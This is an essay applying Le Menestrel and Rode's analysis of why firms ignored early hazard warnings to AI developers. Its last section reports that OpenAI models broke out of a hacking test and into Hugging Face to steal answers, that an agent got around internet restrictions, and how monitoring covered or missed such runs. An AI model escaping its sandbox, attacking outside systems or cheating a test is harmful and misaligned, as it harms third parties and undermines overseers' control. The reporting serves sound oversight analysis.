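# Why businesses ignored early hazard warnings: Le Menestrel and Rode's analysis applied to AI companies

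## Le Menestrel and Rode's explanation

An early warning signal is evidence, often incomplete, that a product or operation may harm people or the environment, before anyone has established the harm. Precaution means acting to prevent possible serious harm before the evidence is conclusive. In their 2013 book chapter *Why did business not react with precaution to early warnings?*, Le Menestrel and Rode asked why companies so rarely responded to early warning signals with precaution. Their explanation starts with money and adds scientific uncertainty, gaps in regulation, and the psychology and culture of the people who run companies.

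### The reports and the method

The chapter comes from the second of two histories of hazards published by the European Environment Agency, an EU body. The first, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), collected 14 case studies, including asbestos, benzene, overfishing and mad cow disease. For each one, the agency asked experts to date the first warnings, explain how people had used or ignored them, and describe the costs. The second *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) extended the approach to leaded petrol, mercury and tobacco smoke, and to newer technologies such as mobile phones and nanotechnology. It has 750 pages and 20 new case studies, according to PreventionWeb's *The cost of ignoring the warning signs*.

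According to the European Environment Agency's *Author biographies*, Marc Le Menestrel taught business at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona and ethics at the business school INSEAD, and Julian Rode was an economist at the Helmholtz Centre for Environmental Research in Leipzig. They looked for patterns in case studies from both volumes and compared those patterns with published research in economics, management and psychology, but gathered no data of their own.

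This method limits what the argument can establish. Most of the cases are false negatives, meaning hazards that somebody warned of and nobody acted on in time. For benzene, the European Environment Agency counts 81 years between the first warning in 1897 and the chemical's withdrawal from most US consumer products in 1978. Such cases can show what failures have in common, but not how many companies heeded a warning and so never became a case study, or whether those companies faced weaker temptations. The agency also examined 88 cases in which critics alleged that regulators had acted on a false alarm, and found that only four were real false alarms. That is reassuring about regulation, but it doesn't establish how many of the warnings that reach a company are unfounded.

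### Four impediments

Le Menestrel and Rode begin with ordinary business decisions. In the standard view of management, a firm exists to earn returns for its owners, and an ethical value is a reason to act only if acting on it adds to expected profit. The firm therefore assesses the risk to its own finances, and counts external costs, the harm its activity causes to others, only when they could lead to a lawsuit, regulation or a damaged reputation. Competitive pressure discourages caution because a rival may take the market that a cautious company leaves. In virtually all the cases Le Menestrel and Rode reviewed, carrying on looked profitable.

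Customers sometimes gave companies a reason to act on warnings. Public worry, for example, helped to end the use of growth hormones and antimicrobials in European meat production. Usually, though, the public knew little of the warning or did not feel at risk. Companies can keep unfavourable information quiet, and earlier work by Le Menestrel and a colleague suggested that consumers reward honest disclosure of bad news only under very limited conditions. Once the news is out, a campaign to change public opinion may cost less than changing the product. Companies' concern for their reputation therefore protects people least when a warning is early, because hardly anyone has heard of it yet.

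Some businesses did push for precaution. The oyster industry of Arcachon, in France, supported restrictions on TBT, a toxic coating for boat hulls, and beekeepers fought the insecticide Gaucho. They were defending their livelihoods against other companies' products, so these cases support the economic explanation more than they weaken it.

Scientific uncertainty makes it easier for companies to put profit ahead of early warnings. Standard risk analysis needs a list of possible outcomes and a probability for each, and for a new chemical or a disturbed ecosystem neither may exist. Even with good data, science alone cannot settle whether 95% or 99% confidence is enough to justify action, and Le Menestrel and Rode treat the acceptable level of risk as an ethical or political question. A company that benefits from delay can present that question as a gap in the science. Deliberately exaggerating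 scientific doubt to delay action is called manufactured uncertainty. In the 1960s, for instance, Monsanto defended PCBs, a family of long-lived industrial chemicals, by arguing that only extensive worldwide research could confirm or refute the early findings.

A company can also bias the evidence without falsifying anything. Readers often judge a hazard by counting the studies that found an effect against those that did not. A firm with money can choose which studies to fund, favour methods likely to give results that suit it, and publish conference proceedings that are not peer reviewed but that later authors still cite. Once outsiders know of such practices, they distrust company research in general, including work by honest firms that want to know the risk.

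In principle the law could correct all of this. The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that a company's only social responsibility is to increase its profits within the rules of the game. Le Menestrel and Rode allow that this might hold under perfect rules, but the rules in their cases were far from perfect. Some agencies had conflicting duties. The British agriculture ministry, for example, had to promote the interests of farmers and the food industry while protecting the public from mad cow disease. Other agencies took advice from people with a stake in the outcome. Company scientists sat on the committee that recommended exposure limits for benzene. Regulators also often depended on the companies themselves for information about hazards.

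The chapter's one link to computing is an article by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, which Le Menestrel and Rode cite as an example of a company recognising a warning first. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) warned that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics could produce things that copy themselves and escape control. Joy thought an intelligent robot possible by 2030. He observed that companies were doing almost all the development of these technologies, and wrote, "There is no profit in publicizing the dangers." The example fits the argument loosely. Joy formed his view from published books and from talks with other technologists, beginning in a hotel bar in 1998. He had no secret test results from Sun, and he made his warning public. Regulators should worry instead about companies that keep evidence of danger to themselves.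 The chapter does not discuss AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta.

Liability law also has gaps. A victim may have to prove that a product was a substantial cause of the harm, which costs the company far less than having to prove that the product caused none. A company may also go bankrupt or dissolve before the harm appears, leaving others to pay. In *Financial Responsibility for Environmental Obligations*, a study of US rules, Boyd (2001) reports that a public fund for cleaning up oil spills had recovered only 19% of its spending from those responsible. Of 40 medium-sized waste disposal firms, 37 had estimated obligations larger than their net worth.

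The remaining impediment is human judgement. People tend to neglect rare dangers they have never experienced, and they give more weight to immediate costs than to later harms. Both tendencies discourage precaution, which has an immediate cost and an uncertain future benefit. Self-serving bias, the tendency to interpret ambiguous situations in one's own interest, makes this worse, and psychologists find that it can work largely without awareness. Early warnings are ambiguous almost by definition, so managers can easily use that ambiguity as an excuse. Company culture can then turn the excuse into a shared belief, as one president of the asbestos maker Manville said of his own firm. The idea that maximising profit is also the best way to serve society makes this easier, because anyone who accepts it sees no conflict between the two.

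Le Menestrel and Rode do not establish how much each impediment contributes. Profit also favored ignoring the warnings in virtually every case, so a review of those cases cannot isolate the effect of psychology. This matters for the choice of remedy because clearer information may change the mind of a manager who has deceived himself, but will do little to change one who understands the danger and ignores it for profit. Outsiders may struggle to tell these managers apart.

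### An illustration in numbers

An invented example shows how the economic and legal parts of the explanation combine. Suppose that keeping a product on the market for one more year earns a firm 100 million euros but has a 5% chance of causing 10 billion in harm. The expected harm is 500 million, five times the gain. But the firm can lose at most its 1 billion in assets, and if the harm occurs, there is only a 40% chance that a court will hold it liable. Its own expected cost is therefore 0.05 × 0.40 × 1 billion, or 20 million. Keeping the product on the market leaves the firm 80 million better off on average, so it will do so if it bases every decision on profit. The remaining 480 million of expected harm is an external cost.

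An assurance bond is money that a company deposits before a risky activity to cover the damage it might cause. Le Menestrel and Rode take the proposal from the legal scholar Douglas Kysar, who recommended such bonds for nanotechnology in *Ecologic* (2010). Under his scheme, a company posts a sum equal to the best current estimate of the largest possible damage. It gets the money back if it can show that the worst damage has not happened or will be smaller than feared. If damage does occur, the bond pays for repair or compensation. Costanza and Perrings pointed out in *A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management* (1990) that such a bond moves the burden of proof from the public to the company and gives the company a strong reason to find out what its activity costs.

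In the example, a bond of 10 billion that the firm forfeits whenever the harm occurs raises its expected cost to 500 million, and it stops. Changing one condition at a time shows where the problem lies:

| Rule | Firm's expected cost | Decision, given a gain of 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 40% chance of liability, assets of 1 billion | 20 million | Carry on |
| Certain liability, assets of 1 billion | 50 million | Carry on |
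| 40% chance of liability, bond of 10 billion | 200 million | Stop |
| Bond of 10 billion, forfeited whenever harm occurs | 500 million | Stop |

Stricter courts alone do not change the decision, because the firm cannot lose more than it owns. With these figures, the firm's limited assets matter more to the decision than the difficulty of proving a case against it.

A firm worth 1 billion cannot deposit a 10 billion bond, however, so it would have to buy a guarantee from a surety company, which promises to pay in return for a premium. FindLaw's *Mining and the Vanishing Surety Bond Market* gives 1% of the bond per year as an example, though the rate varies widely with the operator's financial strength. At 1%, the premium would be 100 million a year, which is the whole of the gain. No sensible surety would offer this firm that rate. Its expected payout would be 500 million, and it could recover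 at most 1 billion of any 10 billion loss, so it would need about 450 million a year to break even. Boyd counts scrutiny by banks and insurers as one of the merits of such rules, since they have commercial reasons to look hard at a risk that the firm would prefer to ignore.

The same bond could also stop a worthwhile activity. If the chance of harm were 0.5%, the expected harm would be 50 million, half the gain, but a 1% premium would still cost 100 million, the whole gain. Kysar presents bonding as a middle course because it lets a risky activity go ahead where a strict reading of precaution might ban it. For a firm that cannot afford the bond, however, the effect is close to a ban. The result depends on the estimate of the worst case, which is hard to make for a new technology.

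### Business actions and political actions

Le Menestrel and Rode draw three lessons from their findings. First, early warning signals often put a company's profit in conflict with health or the environment, and the company expects to do better by not responding. Second, the research environment and the regulatory system can give the company opportunities to undermine the warnings. Third, psychological and cultural factors lead its managers to neglect both the warnings and the conflict of values behind them.

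The point about undermining warnings depends on Le Menestrel and Rode's distinction between business and political actions. A business action is a company's decision about its own product or operation, such as continuing, changing or stopping it. A political action is an attempt to change the rules, science or public opinion that constrain the company. In the illustration, carrying on is a business action, while lobbying to cut the chance of liability from 40% to 20% would be a political action, worth 10 million to the firm. Defeating a law that required the full bond would be worth 80 million, since the firm carries on without the law and stops with it. A remedy that changes business actions can therefore give companies a stronger reason to take political ones. The distinction also weakens Friedman's defence, because a company that helps to write the rules can hardly point to them as an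 outside limit on its conduct.

### Remedies, blame and accountability

The first remedies Le Menestrel and Rode discuss are liability, taxes and bonds, which they think still have much unused potential. They doubt that these measures will ever fully align private and public interests, so they also suggest that public institutions could analyse and publish the dilemmas that early warnings create in a particular industry. Such an account would cover the conflict between profit and possible harm, loopholes in the rules, the temptation to influence regulators or evidence, and the ways managers avoid facing these problems. Le Menestrel and Rode want the descriptions to be factual and as free of judgement as possible, hoping to reduce unconscious denial and encourage responsible firms to share what they have done. They give no example of such a publication changing a company's decision. The proposal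 would also be demanding for public bodies, which, by Le Menestrel and Rode's own account, often rely on industry for information.

Le Menestrel and Rode want regulation to make companies' political actions visible, and their tone is harsher here. When a company goes to great lengths to hide its efforts to influence science or policy, they see the secrecy as a sign of bad faith and of conduct that society would not accept.

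Le Menestrel and Rode are more forgiving of business decisions. They write that blaming companies, particularly with hindsight, "may not always be constructive" because it overlooks the mixed and sometimes contradictory motives of the people involved. Some managers may judge in good faith that a warning is too weak to justify a sacrifice. Others may not see their own bias, or may work in a company whose culture keeps them focused on the short term. In the introduction to the same volume, the European Environment Agency is much blunter, attributing most of the historical harms to "irresponsible corporations".

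Le Menestrel and Rode do not offer these motives as an excuse, and in the same passage they insist on the need to strengthen business accountability. The two positions are compatible because a firm that has posted a bond loses money for causing harm whether it lied or acted in good faith. A society can therefore make companies pay without first determining what their managers believed.

The report was launched at the European Parliament on 23 January 2013. Two days later, in *How to help business actors to apply the Precautionary Principle?*, Le Menestrel (2013) called more directly on companies to work out for themselves what profits they would forgo for the sake of precaution, and what management process they would use to decide. He imagined a company admitting that it could not afford every precaution and naming "the part that we are ready to pay for". Nothing would compel a company to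 keep to its figure, but if it published the figure before a warning arrived, outsiders could at least try to hold the company to it. The firm in the illustration would need a figure of at least 80 million euros, the expected profit that it gives up by stopping.

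## The historical cases and experiments behind the explanation

Le Menestrel and Rode rely on company histories to show that profit drove decisions, and on psychology experiments to show how managers deceive themselves. Four of the histories are detailed enough to compare what a company knew with what it did.

### Leaded petrol

Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, trace leaded petrol to General Motors' rivalry with Ford in the early 1920s. General Motors had a more powerful engine, but the fuel ignited too early and made it "knock". Its chemist Thomas Midgley found that adding tetraethyl lead to the fuel stopped the knocking. In 1922 a chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would hang over busy streets. When the Surgeon General passed on the concern, Midgley replied that the company had given the question "very serious consideration".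 Although the company had no experimental data, he was confident that the average street would be free of detectable lead.

General Motors, DuPont and Standard Oil set up the Ethyl Corporation in 1924 to make the gasoline additive tetraethyl lead, and kept the word "lead" out of the product's name and sales literature. That October, five workers at a Standard Oil site in New Jersey died of lead poisoning and another 35 had severe neurological symptoms. Meanwhile, General Motors was paying the US Bureau of Mines to test the additive on animals, under an agreement that let Ethyl approve drafts of the findings. The Bureau reported no danger to the public. The dean of Harvard Medical School and others objected that the tests were too short and used too few animals.

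At a government conference in May 1925, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that poisoning would develop so slowly that leaded petrol would be used almost everywhere before anyone noticed. Ethyl suspended sales while a committee spent seven months studying 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers. The committee found no good grounds for a ban, but it warned that longer exposure might reveal harm and urged the Public Health Service to seek public money for long-term research. The Service never did the research. For the next 40 years, Ethyl and General Motors funded and conducted all the studies of the lead additive. *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005) also describes the industry financing scientists willing to support it.

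Robert Kehoe's work as head of the industry's laboratory shows how such funding could produce reassuring results without fraud. Kehoe compared workers who handled the additive with men in other jobs at the same plant. He found lead in both groups and concluded that lead was natural and not very harmful, but both groups had breathed the same factory air. He then tested Mexican farmers, found lead in them too, and took this as confirmation. The geochemist Clair Patterson challenged this reasoning in 1965. He and his colleagues estimated that modern human bodies contained some 600 times as much lead as pre-industrial ones, so even the farmers had been exposed and could not serve as a baseline. After Patterson turned down Ethyl's offer of research money, the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute ended their contracts with him.

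The clearest evidence of what General Motors knew concerns alternatives to lead. In 1921 Midgley drove to an engineering meeting on a blend of petrol and 30% alcohol and praised alcohol's "tremendous advantages", although it was expensive. By 1925, with money invested in lead, he and his superior were telling the public that no alternative existed. Needleman also recalled a DuPont employee telling him over dinner that the company's economists had ruled out developing a safer additive because they expected petrol sales to level off. This evidence is weaker because it is one man's memory of a conversation over wine, and the industry had attacked his research.

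General Motors sold Ethyl in 1962. In 1970 it announced that it would fit its cars with catalytic converters and that lead would have to be removed from gasoline because it ruins the converters. Ethyl and DuPont, which still sold the lead additive, sued to block federal limits and lost on appeal in 1976. All three companies had access to the same health research, but they took the side that suited their products, as the economic explanation predicts. Between 1976 and 1980, refiners halved their use of lead and the average American's blood lead fell by 37%.

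### Beryllium and asbestos

Beryllium is a light metal used in nuclear weapons, and breathing its dust can cause an incurable lung disease. In 1947 the US Atomic Energy Commission reported that illness among workers threatened weapons production. It responded with an exposure limit that greatly reduced the disease, according to The Pump Handle (2008), a public health blog. But the limit did not end the disease, and by 1999 the producer Brush Wellman had 127 workers with it.

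In 1986, facing more illness, worried customers and damaging studies, Brush Wellman's senior managers met for two days at a hotel near Cleveland. They wanted to protect the company from "adverse medical, legal, public relations or legislative consequences", according to company records quoted in Toledo Blade's *Brush devised strategy to shape knowledge* (1999). Martin Powers, a former executive who helped devise the strategy, said the company had only wanted to find out what was happening and tell people what it knew. Brush Wellman denied knowingly overexposing workers or misleading regulators.

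Le Menestrel and Rode write that Brush Wellman hired publicists, who reassured customers by dismissing reports of disease at exposures below the limit as scientifically unsound. Part of this account is disputed. David Michaels and Celeste Monforton, who wrote the European Environment Agency's beryllium case study, had cited a proposal to Brush from the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton, but the proposal doesn't establish that Brush accepted it. The Pump Handle (2008) acknowledged that a company representative denied that Brush had hired the firm for such a campaign.

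The company's later conduct fits the idea of manufactured uncertainty better. By the late 1990s it was clear that the limit failed to protect workers. Brush Wellman then started more research and organised a conference that promoted the need for further studies before regulators set a new limit. Scientists could reasonably disagree about the new figure, but waiting for an answer left workers under a limit known to be inadequate.

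Manville, the asbestos producer, is Le Menestrel and Rode's main example of self-deception. They quote one of its presidents, who later said that managers at every level had been "unwilling or unable to believe" that hazards they knew about would do lasting harm. His account may be too kind, because at least some people at Manville understood the danger. In 1949 a company doctor, Kenneth Smith, reported lung damage in asbestos workers who did not yet feel ill, and advised against telling them while they could still work. The company filed for bankruptcy in 1982 to deal with the claims against it.

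Four years later Manville learned that its fiberglass might also be linked to cancer. This time its leaders promptly labelled the product possibly carcinogenic, despite their lawyers' reluctance. Le Menestrel and Rode treat this as proof that a culture of denial can change, and they report that the company gained commercially from its openness. It took nearly five more years to establish that the excess of respiratory cancer among fiberglass workers was too small to justify the label. The decision may still have been sensible given the evidence in 1986. But Manville had just gone bankrupt over an ignored hazard, so its managers may have learned to fear lawsuits rather than to care more about health. The case therefore offers little reason to expect similar openness from a company that has not yet had a comparable disaster.

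### The insecticide Gaucho

Gaucho is a seed coating made by the German company Bayer. Its active ingredient, imidacloprid, spreads through the plant as it grows. French farmers first used it on sunflowers in 1994, and beekeepers soon reported that bees were leaving their hives and not returning. Maxim and van der Sluijs report in *Seed-dressing systemic insecticides and honeybees* that beekeepers put their losses of sunflower honey at 40 to 70%, compared with a normal variation of about 10%.

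The first dispute was over whether bees were exposed to imidacloprid at all. In 1993 Bayer's method could not detect the chemical below 10 parts per billion. When public scientists began their own research in 1997 and 1998, the agriculture ministry told them not to look below that level. Bayer had representatives on the committee that drew up the research protocol. In 1999 a more sensitive study found 3.3 parts per billion in sunflower pollen and 1.9 in nectar, amounts that Bayer's 1993 method would have missed.

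The second dispute was over how much imidacloprid a bee could tolerate. In January 1997 Bayer scientists put the lowest harmful concentration at 5,000 parts per billion. Later studies that Bayer funded put it at 20, and public researchers reported effects at 3. Pollen contained 3.3 parts per billion, so the safety margin was about 1,500 times by the first figure, about six times by the second, and nonexistent by the third. Some of the disagreement was legitimate, because no standard test existed and laboratories measured different effects, from memory to wax production.

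Bayer also took political action. In 1998 its lawyers threatened a public scientist with a defamation suit, and in 2001 it sued three beekeepers' representatives and lost each case. France banned Gaucho on sunflowers in January 1999 but did not ban it on maize until July 2004. By then a scientific committee had found a serious risk, and France's highest administrative court had twice told the minister to reconsider. Sunflowers brought in only 10% of Gaucho's revenue, so the company had much more to lose from a maize ban.

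Schmuck, Maxim and van der Sluijs's *Seed-dressing systemic insecticides and honeybees* presents Bayer's side and a reply from Maxim and van der Sluijs, who wrote the case study. Richard Schmuck, head of environmental safety at Bayer's crop science division, accused them of leaving out studies that found no undue risk, and pointed to reviews that blamed mites and disease for most colony losses. He noted that when the trouble continued after the sunflower ban, Bayer's critics began to blame maize and residues in the soil. Maxim and van der Sluijs replied that the French review he relied on did not examine Gaucho on sunflowers or maize, because France had already banned those uses.

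The beekeepers' warning has held up better than Bayer's assurances, although Gaucho was never shown to be the only cause of their losses. The European Union banned all outdoor use of imidacloprid in 2018. Bayer (2026) now says that two related insecticides have very low toxicity to bees and do not need many of the safeguards that some regulators require for imidacloprid. Neither side judged the evidence neutrally, since the beekeepers also had a financial interest, which gave them a reason to watch their hives and pay for research.

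### Choosing cases by their outcome

Histories like these can establish the order of events, and sometimes what a company knew privately while it said something else in public. They can also suggest a motive, especially when a company's position changes with its interests, as General Motors' did. But they leave out the companies that heeded a warning, so they can't be used to estimate how often companies ignore warnings.

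Disasters that followed ignored warnings don't show how often companies heeded correct warnings, or how many other warnings were wrong. If 20 ignored warnings ended in disaster, companies might have received 40 correct warnings and heeded half of them, or received 200 and heeded 90%.

The European Environment Agency tried to fill part of this gap. For its first volume, it had asked industry for examples of needless precaution and received no suitable ones. For the second, Hansen and Tickner searched systematically for such cases in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, which builds on a journal article, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007). They compiled the 88 alleged false alarms by searching the literature and interviewing experts. They counted a case as a real false alarm only if a regulator had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence had shown with "high confidence",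 meaning at least 67%, that the risk was not there.

| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| There was an alarm but no regulation | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
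| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three false alarms were the US warning label on saccharin, American limits on irradiated food, and a government decision in 1971 to plant extra maize against a crop disease. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced, but their figures support a narrower claim. Without the 32 unsettled cases and the 24 that failed for other reasons, there were 28 real risks and 4 false alarms, so one case in eight was a false alarm. If all the unsettled cases turned out to be harmless, the number of false alarms would rise to 36.

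Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently. In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox forcefully argued that they had labelled highly uncertain risks as real by treating disputed statistical associations as proven causes and regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as facts. Hansen and his co-authors published a reply the same year, and in the later chapter they stand by their main finding while inviting others to repeat the analysis.

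The count also gives little information about warnings to companies, because an unfounded warning qualifies as a false alarm only if it led to regulation. This excludes the scare over coffee and pancreatic cancer, and would also exclude Manville's fiberglass label, which was the company's own decision.

False alarms can also do harm. After an outbreak of swine flu at a US army base in 1976, President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. About 40 million people had the vaccine before officials stopped the programme over a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease. By mid-December they had received reports of 107 cases, including six deaths. No epidemic followed. Hansen and Tickner still think the decision was defensible, because scientists had good reason to fear a virus that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic.

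### The psychology experiments

Historical records rarely show whether a manager believed his own excuses, so Le Menestrel and Rode turn to experiments. Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein describe the most useful ones in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997). Students read the same 27 pages of documents from a Texas court case in which an injured motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000. The researchers randomly assigned each student to one side and asked them to predict the judge's award, with a small bonus for accuracy. Students playing the motorcyclist still predicted about $14,500 more than students playing the driver.

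Pairs of students failed to reach a settlement more often when they learned their roles before reading the documents (28%) than when they learned them afterwards (6%). This suggests that much of the bias arises while people are taking in the evidence, and a company scientist already knows which side he is on when he reads a warning.

The researchers also tested ways to reduce the bias. Telling students about it did not change their own predictions, although it made them expect bias in their opponents. Asking them to list the weaknesses of their own case worked much better, cutting failed negotiations from 35% to 4%. This raises doubts about Le Menestrel and Rode's proposal that public bodies should describe the temptations companies face, since a description alone may only persuade managers that their competitors are biased. Making managers write out the case against their own product looks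 more promising.

Self-serving bias affects how people read evidence, but people can also avoid evidence altogether. In *Willful Ignorance in the Request for Product Information* (2005), Kristine Ehrich and Julie Irwin let consumers choose what to find out about products, such as whether the wood in a desk came from endangered rainforest. Consumers often did not ask for ethical information they would have used if it had been provided.

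Later research supports the general finding. In *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), Linh Vu and colleagues combined the results of experiments with 6,531 participants in total. In the usual version, a person chooses between two payments and can find out, easily and often for free, how each choice would affect somebody else. Forty per cent did not find out. People made generous choices 15.6 percentage points less often when they could remain ignorant than when they were given the information. Le Menestrel and Rode also cite their own 2011 study of decision power and fairness as evidence that people neglect reasoning that would make them responsible for an immoral act.

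Le Menestrel and Rode also cite *See No Evil* (2008), a working paper by Francesca Gino, Don Moore and Max Bazerman on why people overlook unethical behaviour by others. Harvard later found that Gino had committed research misconduct and revoked her tenure in 2025. She denies falsifying data. The findings concerned four other papers, all since retracted: *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient* (2012), *Evil Genius?* (2014), *The Moral Virtue of Authenticity* (2015) and *Why Connect?* (2020). *See No Evil* mostly reviews earlier research. Le Menestrel and Rode use it as one of several sources on ethical blind spots in general, and again to suggest why the public fails to react to corporate misconduct. Their account of managers also draws on other studies, so it does not depend on this one.

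### From students to executives

Students bargaining for a few dollars differ greatly from executives with careers and large budgets at stake, but Babcock and Loewenstein offer some evidence from experienced negotiators. They asked the heads of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania to name districts comparable to their own. Average salaries were $711 higher in the districts the unions chose than in those the boards chose, a difference of about 2.4% of a teacher's pay. The bias was modest, but it appeared among people representing organisations in a negotiation they knew well.

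Groups do not always correct their members' biases. *I Lie? We Lie! Why?* (2018), an experiment by Martin Kocher, Simeon Schudy and Lisa Spantig on lying for money, found that people lied more after discussing the task in a group. The participants gave more arguments for dishonesty than for honesty, and hearing these arguments weakened their belief that others would be honest. This resembles the culture of denial at Manville, although the participants knowingly misreported a result rather than misjudging an ambiguous risk.

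Evidence on company culture is less consistent. In *Business Culture and Dishonesty in the Banking Industry* (2014), Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel André Maréchal asked 128 employees of a large bank to toss coins in private and report the results for money. Those first reminded of their jobs reported 58.2% winning tosses, compared with 51.6% for the others. Zoe Rahwan and colleagues repeated the test with bankers in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region in 2019 and did not find the effect. The banks may differ, or the first result may have been due to chance. The experiments make it reasonable to expect self-serving bias and wilful ignorance from executives, but they can't be used to estimate how strongly either would affect a particular boardroom.

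## How AI companies have responded to warnings about their own systems

### The warning before the Hugging Face attack

Months before OpenAI's models attacked outside companies, two employees emailed top executives to say that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), the executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to keep the models' release on schedule. The employees, who spoke anonymously, said that no new protections followed. Reporters saw the emailed warnings but relied on the employees for this last claim. In a summary published with the article, OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems. But outside security researchers said that OpenAI at first disregarded flaws they had found in its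 systems, according to the copy of the article in Business Standard (2026).

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached the internet during a test of hacking ability and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own test. Better monitoring might have shortened that delay, though nobody has shown that the protections the employees wanted would have stopped the attack.

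OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, a statement published later, in August 2026, gave some support to the employees' complaint. The company said it had focused its monitoring on the work it thought riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. It now monitors all training and testing in which models use tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two involved in the attack. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Heeding the warning would therefore have required a good deal of computing and perhaps delayed a release. Hugging Face bore part of the harm from ignoring it, which made that part an external cost.

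Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on dangerous capabilities, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decision. The leaders who weigh a safeguard are also responsible for the release date it might delay. They may have judged in good faith that the existing protections were enough, but they also had financial and scheduling reasons to reach that conclusion.

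### What staff say

The worry has since spread well beyond two employees. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believe that the most powerful unreleased models can be made safe enough for the public. Some want to keep these models inside the companies, and others want to stop training new ones. Employees also said they feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

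OpenAI answered that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might hold back "even when it costs us". The employees' fears were mostly predictions about what executives would do, so they are weaker evidence than the emails at OpenAI, which concern a decision executives had already made.

Some staff have spoken under their own names. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's staff had but were racing anyway because they believed no rival would be as careful. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that two research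 leaders still at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly backed parts of his account. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Marks wrote that more senior staff are more concerned, and that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

Unlike Manville's managers, who could not or would not believe in lasting harm, senior people at Anthropic say openly that the danger is real. Self-serving bias could still affect what they conclude from it, because the belief that the world is safer if Anthropic stays ahead also justifies its business. That belief may be correct, but the staff's testimony is not enough to determine whether it is.

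Speaking up may also carry a risk. In early October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for the outside groups examining it. The three said publicly that OpenAI had punished them for being outspoken or for working with outsiders, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI said that all three had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and it told staff in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." It called the matter a "breach of trust," according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The public evidence doesn't show who is right. Even if OpenAI is right, colleagues who believe the researchers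 may keep future warnings to themselves.

Testimony of this kind is lopsided. Most of it concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, with little about Google or Meta, and much of it is anonymous. An employee whose warning led to a quiet fix has little reason to call a reporter, so these accounts tend to omit warnings that companies heeded, as do the European Environment Agency's case studies.

### Precautions that cost something

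OpenAI slowed its own work after the Hugging Face attack. It first stopped running its frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August. OpenAI said the security work had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, but gave no figure.

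The attack was one of two reasons for the August pause. The other was preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's own framework. Astra had not yet harmed anyone, so to that extent the pause was a precaution, but the framework, written the year before, already required safeguards during development at that level. The pause was short. OpenAI later told reporters that it had begun training a significantly more powerful model than Astra on 28 August, ten days after its statement.

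A second pause followed in September. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that an agent in a training run had got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. This time the new monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). OpenAI abandoned the run and stopped training its most capable models, although it considered the incident less serious than the earlier ones. The company therefore acted after a failure but before anyone had suffered serious harm.

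Training resumed on 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says that by November the company was training its frontier models without live internet access and reviewing each one before it moved from research to staff use and then to release.

On 28 September, during that second pause, OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised security concerns. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company wanted to limit unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". This is the clearest case of an AI developer heeding its staff before release, and it meant launching later in a fiercely competitive market. Beaumont (2026) noted in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump.

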